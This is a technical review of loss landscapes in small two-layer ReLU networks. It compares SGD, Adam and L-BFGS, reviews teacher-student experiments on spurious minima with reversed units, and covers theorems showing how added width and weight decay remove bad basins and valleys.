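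In one of their examples, a loss with two weights has its minima on an ellipse tilted at 45°. If the ellipse's half-lengths are 2 and 1, their formulas predict that SGD ends at (1.41, 1.41) and Adam at (0.95, 1.58), or at mirror images of these points. The drift along the ellipse takes on the order of 1/η² steps, much longer than reaching the ellipse, so a run that stops when the loss levels off may show little of it.

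Neither preference is better in general. Li and colleagues found that Adam needed fewer examples than SGD to recover a linear rule with 50 nonzero coefficients out of 10,000, but did worse at recovering a low-rank matrix.

The theorem requires a smooth loss and a bounded set of minima. ReLU kinks violate the first condition, and cross-entropy without weight decay violates the second when the network can fit the data. With fixed labels, the noise also shrinks to zero as the errors do. The drift is more relevant to datasets with contradictory labels, where some error always remains.

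### The missing paired experiment

Comparisons often give each optimiser different starting weights, which mixes the effects of the two. Cortesi and colleagues controlled for this in a study of volatility forecasts for S&P 500 stocks. They combined four network architectures with SGD, Adam and a newer optimiser, Muon. Among the twelve combinations, 59 of the 66 pairs had statistically indistinguishable average test errors.

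They then trained each architecture from three shared starts, with the same data order for every optimiser. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from two different optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as predictions from repeated runs of either one. For the fully connected network, SGD and Adam had test errors within 2 × 10⁻⁵ of each other but clearly different predictions. However, the task was regression and the agreement was in test error, so the result doesn't establish that the runs reached equally low training minima.

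There is less evidence for cross-entropy. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (2026) reports that SGD and Adam, each with a tuned learning rate, reached similar training losses on MNIST with a two-layer ReLU network. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, trains two copies of a network from the same initial weights. Near the end of 2,000 passes through the data, the training loss was 0.0545 with SGD and 0.0094 with Adam. This comparison used only one start and one learning rate for each optimiser, and SGD may just have been slower.

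Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with a version of L-BFGS on MNIST. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and used cross-entropy. They ran each method from 75 random starts and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. L-BFGS reached considerably lower losses than SGD, and its solutions were farther apart, with higher loss barriers between them. But L-BFGS used the full dataset at each step while SGD used mini-batches of 64, so batch size could explain part of the difference. Discarding the 27 worst runs also hides how often each method failed.

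Success rates alone don't show whether the optimiser changes the outcome from a given start. In experiments by Świrszcz and colleagues on XOR with two ReLU units, 23% of gradient-descent runs and 28% of Adam runs succeeded. If every start that worked for gradient descent also worked for Adam, the outcomes would differ for 5% of starts. If no start worked for both, they would differ for 51%.

To test whether the choice of optimiser matters, one could run gradient descent, SGD, Adam and L-BFGS from the same few thousand starts on a small cross-entropy problem and count the starts from which only some of the methods succeed. Each method would need its own tuned step size and runs long enough to distinguish slow progress from being stuck. No published study appears to have done this for small two-layer ReLU networks.

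## What happens in experiments when hidden units are added?

Wider networks succeed more often on XOR. The most detailed experiments on why this happens use a teacher–student setting. A fixed network with h* hidden units (the teacher) produces the target for every input, and a second network with h units (the student) learns to match it from random starting weights. These experiments use squared loss instead of cross-entropy, and an effectively infinite supply of Gaussian inputs instead of a fixed dataset. The lowest possible loss is zero whenever the student has at least as many units as the teacher, so any run that settles above zero has missed the global minimum.

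The networks have no biases, and all their output weights are fixed at 1:

- student: f(x) = Σⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to h;
- teacher: g(x) = Σⱼ max(0, tⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to h*.

The teacher's weight vectors tⱼ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The loss is L = ½E[(f(x) − g(x))²], where E is the average over all Gaussian inputs. A formula gives this average exactly. If φ is the angle between w and t, then

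E[max(0, w·x) max(0, t·x)] = ‖w‖‖t‖(sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ)/(2π).

A program can therefore run gradient descent on the true expected loss without drawing a single data point.

### One or two units more than the teacher

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for every combination of sizes up to 20 units. Each run continued until the gradient for every unit was shorter than 10⁻⁹. As an earlier section explained, a short gradient doesn't prove that a minimum is nearby, so they added a proof for each suspicious end point:

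1. Discard points with a loss below 0.001, which are probably close to the global minimum.
2. At each remaining point, use arithmetic with guaranteed precision to find an upper bound ε on the length of the gradient, a lower bound λ on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and an upper bound B on the third derivatives nearby.
3. By Taylor's theorem, a move of length t in any direction changes the loss by at least −εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6. If ε is small enough, this is positive at some small distance r, only slightly more than 2ε/λ.
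4. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre. The lowest point in the ball must lie inside it, so it is a local minimum.
5. Check that the loss can't fall to zero within the distance r. If it can't, the minimum is spurious.

In every verified case, the minimum was less than 2 × 10⁻⁶ from the point where the run stopped. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum:

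| Teacher units h* | h = h* | h = h* + 1 | h = h* + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 12.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 12 | 58.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 14 | 73.6 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 16 | 85.1 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 18 | 90.0 | 36.9 | 0 |
| 19 | 93.4 | 49.1 | not tested |
| 20 | 94.0 | not tested | not tested |

Failures become more common down each column because the teacher grows along with the student. Across each row, the task stays the same while the student grows. With ten teacher units, one extra student unit cuts the failure rate from about a third to one in a thousand. One extra unit helps less as the teacher grows, and the same may be true of two extra units with teachers larger than those tested. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%.

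The spurious minima still fit the teacher fairly closely. When the student and teacher were the same size, the average loss at these minima was between 0.02 and 0.033. A student that output the best constant would have a loss of about 0.17h*, or 1.02 with six teacher units and 3.41 with twenty. The trapped students therefore account for roughly 98% to 99% of the variance in the teacher's output. Two restarts can end at clearly different losses while both look successful by ordinary standards.

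### Units that point the wrong way

All three failed runs with six units ended at the same minimum, apart from the order of the units and inputs. If we choose the inputs so that teacher unit j responds only to input xⱼ, the student's weights are:

| | Weight on x₁ | Weight on its own input | Weight on each other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | −0.60 | (x₁ is its own input) | 0.22 |
| Units 2 to 6 | 0.31 | 0.99 | −0.05 |

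Units 2 to 6 nearly match their teacher units. Unit 1 points away from the teacher unit it should match, and the other five tilt towards x₁, which compensates for the mismatch.

The identity max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 explains how such a mistake can persist. Reversing a unit changes the sign of the first term but leaves the second alone, so a reversed unit gets half its job right. Gaussian inputs are symmetric around zero, so errors in the two halves are uncorrelated and the loss splits into two parts:

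L = ⅛‖Σwⱼ − Σtⱼ‖² + ⅛E[(Σ|wⱼ·x| − Σ|tⱼ·x|)²].

Suppose five units match the teacher exactly and the sixth is exactly reversed. The first part of the loss is then ½ and the second is zero. The other units can remove most of the first part by tilting slightly, which increases the second part a little. At the actual minimum, the total loss is 0.0251, of which the first part contributes 0.0005.

This repair keeps unit 1 pointing the wrong way. If unit 1 alone now reversed direction, the student would respond too strongly to x₁, and the loss would rise from 0.025 to 0.31. Unit 1 also can't turn gradually, because on the way it would stop supplying the |x₁|/2 that it now correctly supplies.

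In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli attribute each of the distinct loss levels mentioned earlier to a different number of reversed units. The expected loss depends only on the dot products of the student's units with each other and with the teacher's units. To predict the levels from these dot products, they assume that all reversed units behave alike, and that all the others do too. When the student and teacher are the same size, this leaves 11 equations in 11 unknowns, whatever that size is. The predicted losses match the peaks in a histogram of 10,000 runs.

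The levels also appear when the teacher's weights are random and only approximately perpendicular. The peaks are slightly blurred with 784 inputs and broader with 196, but they stay centred on the predicted losses.

With 17 teacher units, the percentages of 10,000 runs that ended with each number of reversed units were:

| Reversed units | h = 17 | h = 18 | h = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
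| 1 | 27.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0 |
| Remainder | 3.85 | 18.79 | 0.01 |

Given these shares, two independent restarts would end at different losses about 78% of the time with 17 units, about 60% with 18 and 0.7% with 19. A 95% chance of reaching the global minimum at least once requires 22 runs with 17 units, 4 with 18 and one with 19. Adding two units takes much less computation than doing 21 more runs.

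Huang and colleagues describe their failure rates as close to those of Safran and Shamir. The rates are close when the networks are the same size (94.76% against 94% for 20 units), but less so with one extra unit. In a separate count, Huang and colleagues found 36.88% of runs at spurious minima for h* = 17 and 1.93% for h* = 10, compared with Safran and Shamir's 20.9% and 0.1%. Safran and Shamir's proof failed for another 2.4% of runs at h* = 17, but including those runs would explain little of the difference. Both teams still found that one extra unit removes most of the failures at these sizes.

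Results with other activation functions are consistent with the explanation. Huang and colleagues again found reversed units with leaky ReLU (slope 0.01 for negative inputs), which also has a part that doesn't depend on the unit's sign. They found none with the error function, an S-shaped curve. It has no such part, so a reversed unit's output would be entirely wrong.

### Variants of gradient descent

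Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other training methods. One also trains the output weights. Another keeps every unit's weight vector at a fixed length, and the third also keeps the weight vectors perpendicular to each other. Each entry is the percentage of 10,000 runs that they counted as reaching the global minimum, again with 17 teacher units:

| Method | h = 17 | h = 18 | h = 19 |
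|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 13.25 | 64.18 | 77.50 |
| Output weights also trained | 13.24 | 67.91 | 99.48 |
| Fixed length | 14.12 | 58.35 | no convergence |
| Fixed length and perpendicular | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence |

The first row doesn't match the earlier table. With 19 units, plain gradient descent reaches the global minimum in 77.50% of runs in this table but 99.63% in the earlier one, and chance can't explain a gap of 22 points between two sets of 10,000 runs. The paper's appendix repeats the count for 17 units (13.18%) and 18 units (57.50%) but not for 19. The higher figure more plausibly describes where runs finally end, because if more than a fifth of them ended at spurious minima, Safran and Shamir would almost certainly have seen some in their 1,000 runs at the same sizes. The other figure may be lower because some runs were still descending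 when training stopped, although Huang and colleagues don't give this as the reason.

The figure of 58.35% for fixed-length units also needs careful interpretation. A student with 18 such units can't match 17 teacher units exactly, because the spare unit can't shrink to zero, and two units can't shorten and point in the same direction to match one teacher unit together. The appendix, which gives an almost identical percentage, counts any loss below 0.1 as success. Many of the spurious minima found by ordinary gradient descent would also count as successes by that standard. With 19 fixed-length units, the best loss was about 0.355.

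Units constrained to be perpendicular can't tilt towards a neglected input, so they can't compensate as described above, and the discrete levels disappear. The method worked with only two units, but with 17 units in both networks it didn't improve the results, and the final losses ranged from about 0.18 to 0.30. Huang and colleagues suggest that units normally pass through a stage where they overlap before each matches its own teacher unit, and that the constraint blocks this stage.

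SGD doesn't escape the local minima either, at least in the limit that Huang and colleagues analyse. If every step uses fresh data, the number of inputs is large and the learning rate is small enough, SGD follows the same path as gradient flow and stops at the same minima.

### How an extra unit opens a way down

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, add a unit to a student network at a spurious minimum by splitting one of its units, with weights w, into two units with weights αw and (1 − α)w, for some α between 0 and 1. The two units together compute what the original unit computed, so the loss is the same and the gradient is still zero.

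Now move the parts slightly in opposite directions, to αw + εu and (1 − α)w − εu. Where both are active, the changes cancel. Where both are inactive, nothing happens. But in a thin strip around the surface w·x = 0, where the original unit switched on, one part is active and the other is not, and their combined output is slightly higher than before. If the student's output was too low along this strip, the loss falls. More exactly, the loss falls for small ε if the average of

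(f(x) − g(x))(u·x)²

over the inputs with w·x = 0 is negative. The point is then a saddle. The original network can't make this move because it has only one unit there, and shifting it changes the output over half of the input space.

At the bad six-unit minimum, a direct calculation shows that a suitable direction u exists for each of the six units, so the point is no longer a minimum after any one of them is split. At a global minimum, no such direction exists because f(x) − g(x) is zero everywhere, so the point remains a minimum after a split.

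Safran and colleagues prove that at least one unit offers such an escape at every spurious minimum of a student with h ≤ h*, provided the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most h*. At the six-unit minimum they add up to 5.98. They could not prove that all minima satisfy this condition, so they tested it with 500 runs for each size from 6 to 100 units, plus 100 runs from very large starting weights. Every minimum they found satisfied it, and at each one, splitting any unit would have produced a saddle.

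Huang and colleagues tested the escape directly by placing networks at spurious minima, adding small random noise to the weights and continuing training. The networks returned to the minimum when the sizes were equal, but moved away when they had an extra unit.

The extra unit also changes the global minima. When the student and teacher have the same number of units, these minima are isolated points, and the loss curves upwards around each in every direction, with Hessian eigenvalues of at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09. With one more student unit, two student units can split one teacher unit between them in any proportion, so the isolated points become continuous sets. Safran and colleagues prove that the loss is no longer convex near these sets. Many more runs reach a global minimum as width increases, even though the loss around it becomes less favourable by the usual standards of optimisation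 theory.

### Traps that survive

The splitting argument covers only minima that a wider network inherits from a smaller one, so it doesn't rule out new ones. The smallest example of a new minimum that Safran and Shamir found has eight teacher units and nine student units. Seven student units each nearly match one teacher unit. The other two point away from the eighth teacher unit, at an angle of 40° to each other. Because of that angle, they are not two parts of one split unit, so this minimum is not a copy of one from an eight-unit student.

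Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, work out how many extra units it takes to remove particular kinds of minimum. They classify a minimum by its symmetry, meaning the ways one can reorder the inputs and the units together without changing the weights. Two of their families show how much the answer can vary:

- **Every unit reversed.** This is the most symmetric family, with a loss that tends to ½ − 1/π, or about 0.18, as the network grows. One extra unit turns these minima into saddles with h* − 1 downhill directions.
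- **One teacher unit missed.** The six-unit and nine-unit examples belong here. With equal sizes, these minima exist from six units upwards. They survive one extra unit if the teacher has at least eight, and become saddles with two extra units.

The family that is harder to remove has the lower loss, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/h*. Gradient descent from standard random starts doesn't find the first family, even where it consists of true minima.

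Arjevani and Field also calculate the smallest Hessian eigenvalue for the second family. To leading order for large networks, it is 0.091 with equal sizes, 0.004 with one extra unit, and −0.12 or lower with two, at which point the family no longer consists of minima. They argue that a minimum's basin of attraction shrinks quickly as this eigenvalue nears zero, because saddles approach the minimum from many directions. This would explain why runs with one extra unit rarely end in the second family, although its minima still exist.

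Their proof seems to conflict with the claim by Huang and colleagues that one extra unit removes all minima with a single reversed unit. Part of the conflict may come from how reversed units are counted, since two student units in the nine-unit example point away from the same teacher unit. The proof and the verified example are better evidence about whether the minimum exists than a search that found no solution. However, the count of zero in 10,000 runs is better evidence about how often training ends there.

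Huang and colleagues agree that some traps with two or more reversed units remain after hidden units are added. With 17 teacher units and 19 student units, a few runs still reached these traps. With 20 teacher units and 22 student units, some of their runs again got stuck at high losses. It is unclear how many extra units would be needed for a much larger teacher.

For other teachers, spurious minima may remain however many hidden units are added. The planar teacher in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, described earlier, has a spurious minimum at every student width. Its three weight vectors are not perpendicular, so the theorem of Safran and colleagues doesn't apply. At each such minimum, there must be at least one student unit that can be split without creating a path to lower loss.

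Measuring only the curvature where a run stopped would not show whether it had reached a spurious minimum or the global minimum. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for students with no more units than inputs, the Hessian eigenvalues at several kinds of spurious minimum match those at the global minimum up to terms of order 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs.

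For networks with one input and one output, *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much adding a hidden unit multiplies the chance that the starting weights lie within a distance ε of a global minimum. The bound guarantees an improvement only when (h + 1)² times the total size of the teacher's output weights is large compared with ε^(−1/4), so it is of little use for very small networks. In the paper's experiments with deeper students, both Adam and SGD converged in fewer steps as the width grew.

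### Restarts when the width stays fixed

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* that restarts can be enough on their own. Their student is a small convolutional network whose h hidden units all apply the same input weights w to non-overlapping parts of the input. Training changes both w and the output weights vⱼ. The teacher has the same form and number of units, with input weights t and output weights v*ⱼ. The loss is again squared error over Gaussian inputs.

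Gradient descent turns w towards t while Σ vⱼv*ⱼ is positive and away from t while it is negative. If the sum stays negative, the run ends at a spurious minimum where w points in the opposite direction to t. The output weights vⱼ also change during training, so a sum that starts negative can become positive, and w then turns towards t.

Du and colleagues measured the success rate with 5,000 random starts per setting. It depends on the ratio (Σ v*ⱼ)²/Σ v*ⱼ², which is zero if the teacher's output weights cancel and equals h if they are all the same:

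| Hidden units | Ratio 0 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 9 | Ratio 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 49 | 50% | 61% | 78% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 57% | 63% | 90% |

Even in the worst column, the chance that ten independent restarts all fail is less than one in a thousand. Du and colleagues also give a method that doesn't depend on a lucky start. It trains from four versions of one random start: the original, one with the sign of w flipped, one with the signs of the output weights flipped, and one with both flipped. If the starting output weights are small enough, at least one of the four runs reaches the global minimum. For some teachers, with high probability, at least one of the others ends at the spurious minimum.

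For a fixed ratio above zero, success becomes rarer as the number of units grows. This is consistent with extra units helping, because the teacher grows too, as it does down the columns of Safran and Shamir's table.

### From Gaussian data to a fixed dataset with cross-entropy

Some of these spurious minima should remain when the data is a large finite dataset instead of infinite. The expected loss is higher on a small sphere around each verified minimum than at its centre. With enough data points, the average loss over the dataset is close enough to the expected loss that this stays true, so there is still a local minimum inside the sphere. Safran and Shamir use a similar argument to show that nearly all random teachers of these sizes have spurious minima when there are enough inputs. *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (2020) likewise finds that its infinite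 families of spurious minima remain after small changes to the teacher. Arjevani and Field mention numerical evidence that minima on finite datasets have similar symmetries. But the difference in loss between the sphere and its centre is tiny, so the argument may need a great deal of data. It fails on small datasets that the student can fit exactly in many ways, where theorems that compare h with n are more useful.

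Changing the loss matters more. Suppose the label is 1 when the teacher's output is above its average and 0 otherwise, and we give the student an adjustable output bias. A student at one of the spurious minima follows the teacher closely, and if its errors were roughly Gaussian, it would misclassify about 3% to 5% of inputs. On a dataset of ten points, it would often classify everything correctly. Cross-entropy could then fall towards zero as the output weights and bias grew, so the student would not be stuck at the spurious minimum. On 1,000 points, it would misclassify dozens, so increasing the output weights and bias could not bring the loss to zero. Training would not necessarily get stuck nearby, though, because the gradients of the two losses differ.

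The closest match to the experiments is a classification problem with random labels, where the teacher's output sets the probability p(x) of label 1. With infinite data, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when f = g. Near that point, the excess loss is approximately

½E[p(x)(1 − p(x))(f(x) − g(x))²],

which is squared loss with less weight on inputs where the teacher is confident. At the six-unit minimum, f and g typically differ by about 0.22, small enough for this approximation to be reasonable. The new weights could still shift the minimum or turn it into a saddle, and none of these experiments tests that.

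Units can be reversed even without squared loss or Gaussian inputs. On any dataset, a unit and its reversed copy differ only by a linear function, and other units may be able to supply part of that function by adjusting their weights. Gaussian symmetry makes this correction unusually easy because it keeps the two kinds of error from interacting. On data without that symmetry, units can still be reversed, but the losses at which runs get stuck and the number of extra units needed to prevent this could be quite different.

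## What has been proved about width and bad minima?

For a two-layer ReLU network with as many hidden units as data points in a finite dataset, there is always a path from the starting weights to the lowest loss, and the loss never rises along it. Networks of this width or wider also have bad local minima. Both can be true because a local minimum may be part of a flat region that leads to lower loss.

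### Plateaus, basins and valleys

We can picture the loss as a hillside in profile. From left to right, the ground drops, runs level, and then drops again to the lowest point. Every point inside the level stretch is a local minimum, because no small step from it leads downhill. But we can walk across the stretch without climbing and then continue down. If the ground instead rises at the right-hand end before the final drop, we have to climb to get out, and the level stretch is a basin.

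*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2018) defines a basin as a closed, bounded set of weights with strictly higher loss everywhere just outside it. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) studies spurious valleys. For any level c, the weights with loss at most c form one or more connected pieces, and a piece is a spurious valley if it contains no global minimum. Unlike a basin, a spurious valley can be unbounded.

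This definition needs a small change under cross-entropy. If the network can fit the data, the loss has no global minimum, so every piece would count as a spurious valley. A piece should count as one only if the loss within it cannot get arbitrarily close to the infimum over all weights.

A loss without spurious valleys has no bad basins either, but it can still have bad local minima on plateaus.

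### Fitting the data with the output layer alone

The theorems about large widths rest on a fact from linear algebra. Let H be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the output of hidden unit j on data point i, where there are n data points. If we ignore the output bias, the network's outputs on the data are Hv, where v is the vector of output weights. If H has n linearly independent columns, then for any n target outputs there is a v that produces them.

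For example, take the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 0 and 1, and three units with input weight 1 and biases −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Output weights of 2, −8 and 16 give outputs of 1, −1 and 1, so the network classifies all three points correctly. The same construction works for any n distinct points. We choose a direction along which no two points coincide, put the points in order, and let one unit switch on just before each point. H then has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it, so its columns are independent. (The biases are necessary. Without them, every unit's outputs on the inputs 1 and 2 are a multiple of (1, 2), so H never has two independent columns.)

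With such an H, we can lower the loss by changing only the output weights v. Let u be output weights that give an output of 1 on every point with label 1 and −1 on every point with label 0. Moving from v to v + tu adds t to every margin, so the cross-entropy falls steadily towards zero as t grows. For squared loss, we move v in a straight line to weights that fit the targets exactly. The loss never rises along this line because it is convex and lowest at the end.

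If H has fewer than n independent columns but the network has at least n units, we can first repair it:

1. Find a unit whose outputs on the data are a combination of the other units' outputs.
2. Shift its output weight onto those units until its own is zero. The network's outputs on the data stay the same.
3. Move its input weights and bias, which now have no effect on the loss, until its outputs are independent of the others'.
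4. Repeat until H has n independent columns.

The training loss therefore has no spurious valleys when h ≥ n. Venturi and colleagues prove this for any continuous activation, any dataset of n points and any convex loss, including cross-entropy. An output bias acts as an extra column of H, so a network with one needs only n − 1 hidden units.

XOR therefore has no spurious valleys with four units, or with three if the output has a bias. Yet in experiments by Świrszcz and colleagues, gradient descent failed in 30% of runs with four ReLU units and 11% with seven. A path to the global minimum exists, but gradient descent can't follow it across a level stretch.

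### Width removes basins, not local minima

Li and colleagues prove that a network of any depth has no bad basins if its last hidden layer has at least n units. The result holds for any continuous activation and any convex loss, including cross-entropy. It requires at least one input coordinate to have a different value for every data point.

The proof starts with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, for which almost any small change of the weights makes the columns of H independent. From there, a path of strictly falling loss leads towards the lowest value. The proof then approximates other activations, including ReLU, by functions of this kind to show that networks using them have no bad basins either. For ReLU, however, a strictly falling path isn't guaranteed, because if every unit is off on all the data by some margin, H stays zero after any small change of the weights.

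They also show that a smaller width is not always enough. For any n distinct inputs on a line, they find targets for which a network with n − 1 units has a strict local minimum above the lowest loss.

That network can't be an ordinary ReLU network without weight decay, however, because such networks have no basins at any width. Rescaling a unit traces an unbounded curve of equal loss. The curve must leave any bounded set, and where it does, the loss just outside the set equals the loss inside. (If a unit's weights are all zero, changing its output weight alone gives the same result.) So for these networks, the theorem about basins excludes something that never occurs, and only the theorem about valleys is informative.

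The stronger claim, that wide networks have no bad local minima, is false for ReLU, although Li and colleagues trace it to a classical paper that stated it as a theorem. All h units can be dead however large h is, but this rarely happens at a random start in a wide network. On XOR with Gaussian weights and biases, each unit starts dead with probability 28%, so all the units start dead in 7.8% of two-unit networks and 0.0003% of ten-unit networks.

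### Weight decay and its thresholds

A small example shows that a ReLU network with weight decay can have local minima that aren't global, even when h ≥ n + 1. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) write in *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* that all local minima are global at that width, citing a 2017 theorem by Haeffele and Vidal. Weight decay does seem to remove the bad minima caused by dead units, because it pulls a dead unit's weights towards zero, and a unit whose weights are all zero can become active after an arbitrarily small change.

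In the earlier three-point problem (inputs −1, 0 and 1, labels 1, 0 and 1, cross-entropy, λ = 0.01, no output bias), the stuck run computed 3.48 max(0, x) and had a penalised loss of 0.507, while the minimum is 0.191. Four identical units, each with input weight 0.93, bias 0 and output weight 0.93, compute the same function. After any small change, all four units still point in nearly the same direction and are inactive at −1. In the other nearby directions, |g|, which measures how much a new unit would help, is below λ. So no small change lowers the penalised loss, and the network is at a bad local minimum with n + 1 units. Dividing the function among more identical units gives a bad local minimum at any larger width.

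This minimum is part of a plateau, though. Three of the units can gradually take over the fourth unit's share without changing the penalised loss, until the fourth unit's weights are all zero. Those weights can then grow so that the unit is active at −1, which lowers the loss.

Kim and colleagues prove that if h ≥ n + 1, there is a path from any weights to any global minimum along which the penalised loss never rises. Their proof uses the convex version of the training problem and holds for any loss that is strictly convex in the network's output, such as cross-entropy.

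They also work out when the global minima are connected to each other. Let h₁ be the smallest number of units in any optimal network. Let h₂ be the largest number of units in an optimal network whose hidden units have linearly independent outputs on the data.

| Width | Global minima of the penalised loss |
|---|---|
| h = h₁ | finitely many separate points |
| h ≥ h₁ + 1 | a continuous path joins at least some of them |
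| h = h₂ | at least one is isolated |
| h ≥ h₂ + 1 | none is isolated, and each connects to its own reorderings |
| h ≥ n + 1 or h ≥ h₁ + h₂ | all form one connected set |

Their example has two points, at −√3 and √3, both with target 1. With squared loss and a penalty strength of 0.1, the best output at both points is 0.95. A single unit can produce this output with a constant function. Two units, each active on one of the points, can produce it at the same penalised loss with a function that dips to 0.475 at x = 0. So h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2. A two-unit network has both kinds of global minimum, and every path between them passes through higher loss. With three units, one kind can change gradually into the other at constant loss. If both points have label 1 and we use cross-entropy with a weak enough penalty, only the value 0.95 changes.

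For the three points at −1, 0 and 1, the best network is unique apart from the order of its units, and h₁ = h₂ = 3. The six possible orderings are isolated from each other when the network has three units, but adding a fourth unit connects them.

These thresholds can shift if other settings change with the width. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ₂-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) covers this case, where the threshold h₂ depends on h.

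### How much of weight space is bad?

Bad minima would matter little if they took up a tiny share of weight space. Choromanska and colleagues (2015) made an early argument that they do in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, using an analogy with spin glasses, which are disordered magnets whose energy has many local minima. The analogy suggested that local minima with high loss become exponentially rare as networks grow.

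Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, object that this argument replaces the units' activations with independent random variables. In a real network, the weights and the data determine which units are on. If a unit's states on 1,000 points were independent coin flips, it would be dead with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but the probability calculated earlier for data in the unit square is at least 28%. The analogy is now mainly of historical interest.

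Soudry and Hoffer also criticise a 2016 proof in which Soudry and Carmon added tiny random changes to the units' slopes and concluded that every differentiable local minimum has zero loss. By continuity, a tiny change can't remove the loss at a bad minimum unless the weights go to infinity or the minimum moves to a kink.

Later proofs keep the real activations and count equations. Let eᵢ be the error on point i, which is p(xᵢ) − yᵢ for cross-entropy and f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for squared loss. At a stationary point away from the kinks, every unit with a nonzero output weight satisfies

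Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ, 1) = 0, summing over the points on which the unit is active.

At a stationary point, each unit with d inputs gives d + 1 equations for the n errors. If n of these equations are independent, every error must be zero. Under squared loss, such a stationary point is a global minimum. Under cross-entropy, the errors are never exactly zero at finite weights, so a cell (a region with fixed activation patterns) that passes this test contains no stationary point, unless some output weights are zero. This requires roughly n/d units instead of n, because every input weight contributes an equation.

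On XOR, we can apply the test by hand. The output bias adds the equation Σᵢ eᵢ = 0. If no unit is active on all four points, a cell passes exactly when the units between them are active on at least three. With zero starting biases and symmetric random input weights, the probability of starting in such a cell is

1 − 3(1/2)^h + 2(3/8)^h.

| Hidden units | Starts in a cell that passes | Successful runs (Świrszcz and colleagues, gradient descent) |
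|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 23% |
| 3 | 73% | 47% |
| 4 | 85% | 70% |
| 7 | 98% | 89% |

Both percentages rise with width, but fewer runs succeed than start in a good cell. A run can leave its first cell when a unit switches off on a training point, and then get stuck in another cell.

Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, prove how common good cells are. Suppose the data are n distinct points on a line and the hidden units have biases. Each unit then has 2n possible activation patterns, because it is active on one side of its switching point. If

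h ≥ 2n log(n/ε),

at most a share ε of the cells can contain a bad local minimum. The logarithm comes from the coupon collector's problem: the random switching points must between them fall into every gap between neighbouring data points. For ten points and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 106 units. On a line, the theorem also covers minima at kinks. With slightly more than that number of units for each sign of output weight, most cells also contain a global minimum.

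Cells vary in size, so a share of cells isn't the same as a share of random starts. A second theorem shows that, for ten evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 and weights and biases in the same range, 96 units are enough for good cells to fill 95% of the volume.

With several inputs, the required width is the larger of n/d and a term of order log(n/(εd)). But this result counts all 2^(nh) conceivable activation patterns, and all of them can occur only when d ≥ n, in which case a linear function can usually fit the data without any hidden units.

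Karhadkar and colleagues avoid this problem with a theorem about Gaussian random weights. It uses a number γ that is small when data points are hard to tell apart, and requires

h ≥ (8/γ²) log(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1).

If the inputs are perpendicular to each other, γ is ½. If two of them are only 0.1 radians apart in direction, γ is at most 0.032, and the bound exceeds 40,000 units for d = 10 and ε = 0.05. In experiments with Gaussian data and 100 random starts per setting, much smaller widths were enough. The width needed grew in proportion to n, and more slowly when there were more inputs.

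All these proofs are for squared loss, but whether the equations are independent doesn't depend on the loss. So in the good cells, cross-entropy also has no stationary points that lie away from the kinks and have all output weights nonzero. The result about kinks needs a separate proof for cross-entropy.

### Large datasets with few units

Soudry and Hoffer consider networks whose input weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian. They prove that, as n grows, the weights become exponentially less likely to land in a cell with a local minimum that misclassifies more than a share ε of the n training points than in a cell with a global minimum. The theorem covers ReLU and leaky ReLU networks with squared loss and Gaussian inputs. The input dimension d must grow faster than √n, and the width must exceed about n(log n)⁴/d while staying below n.

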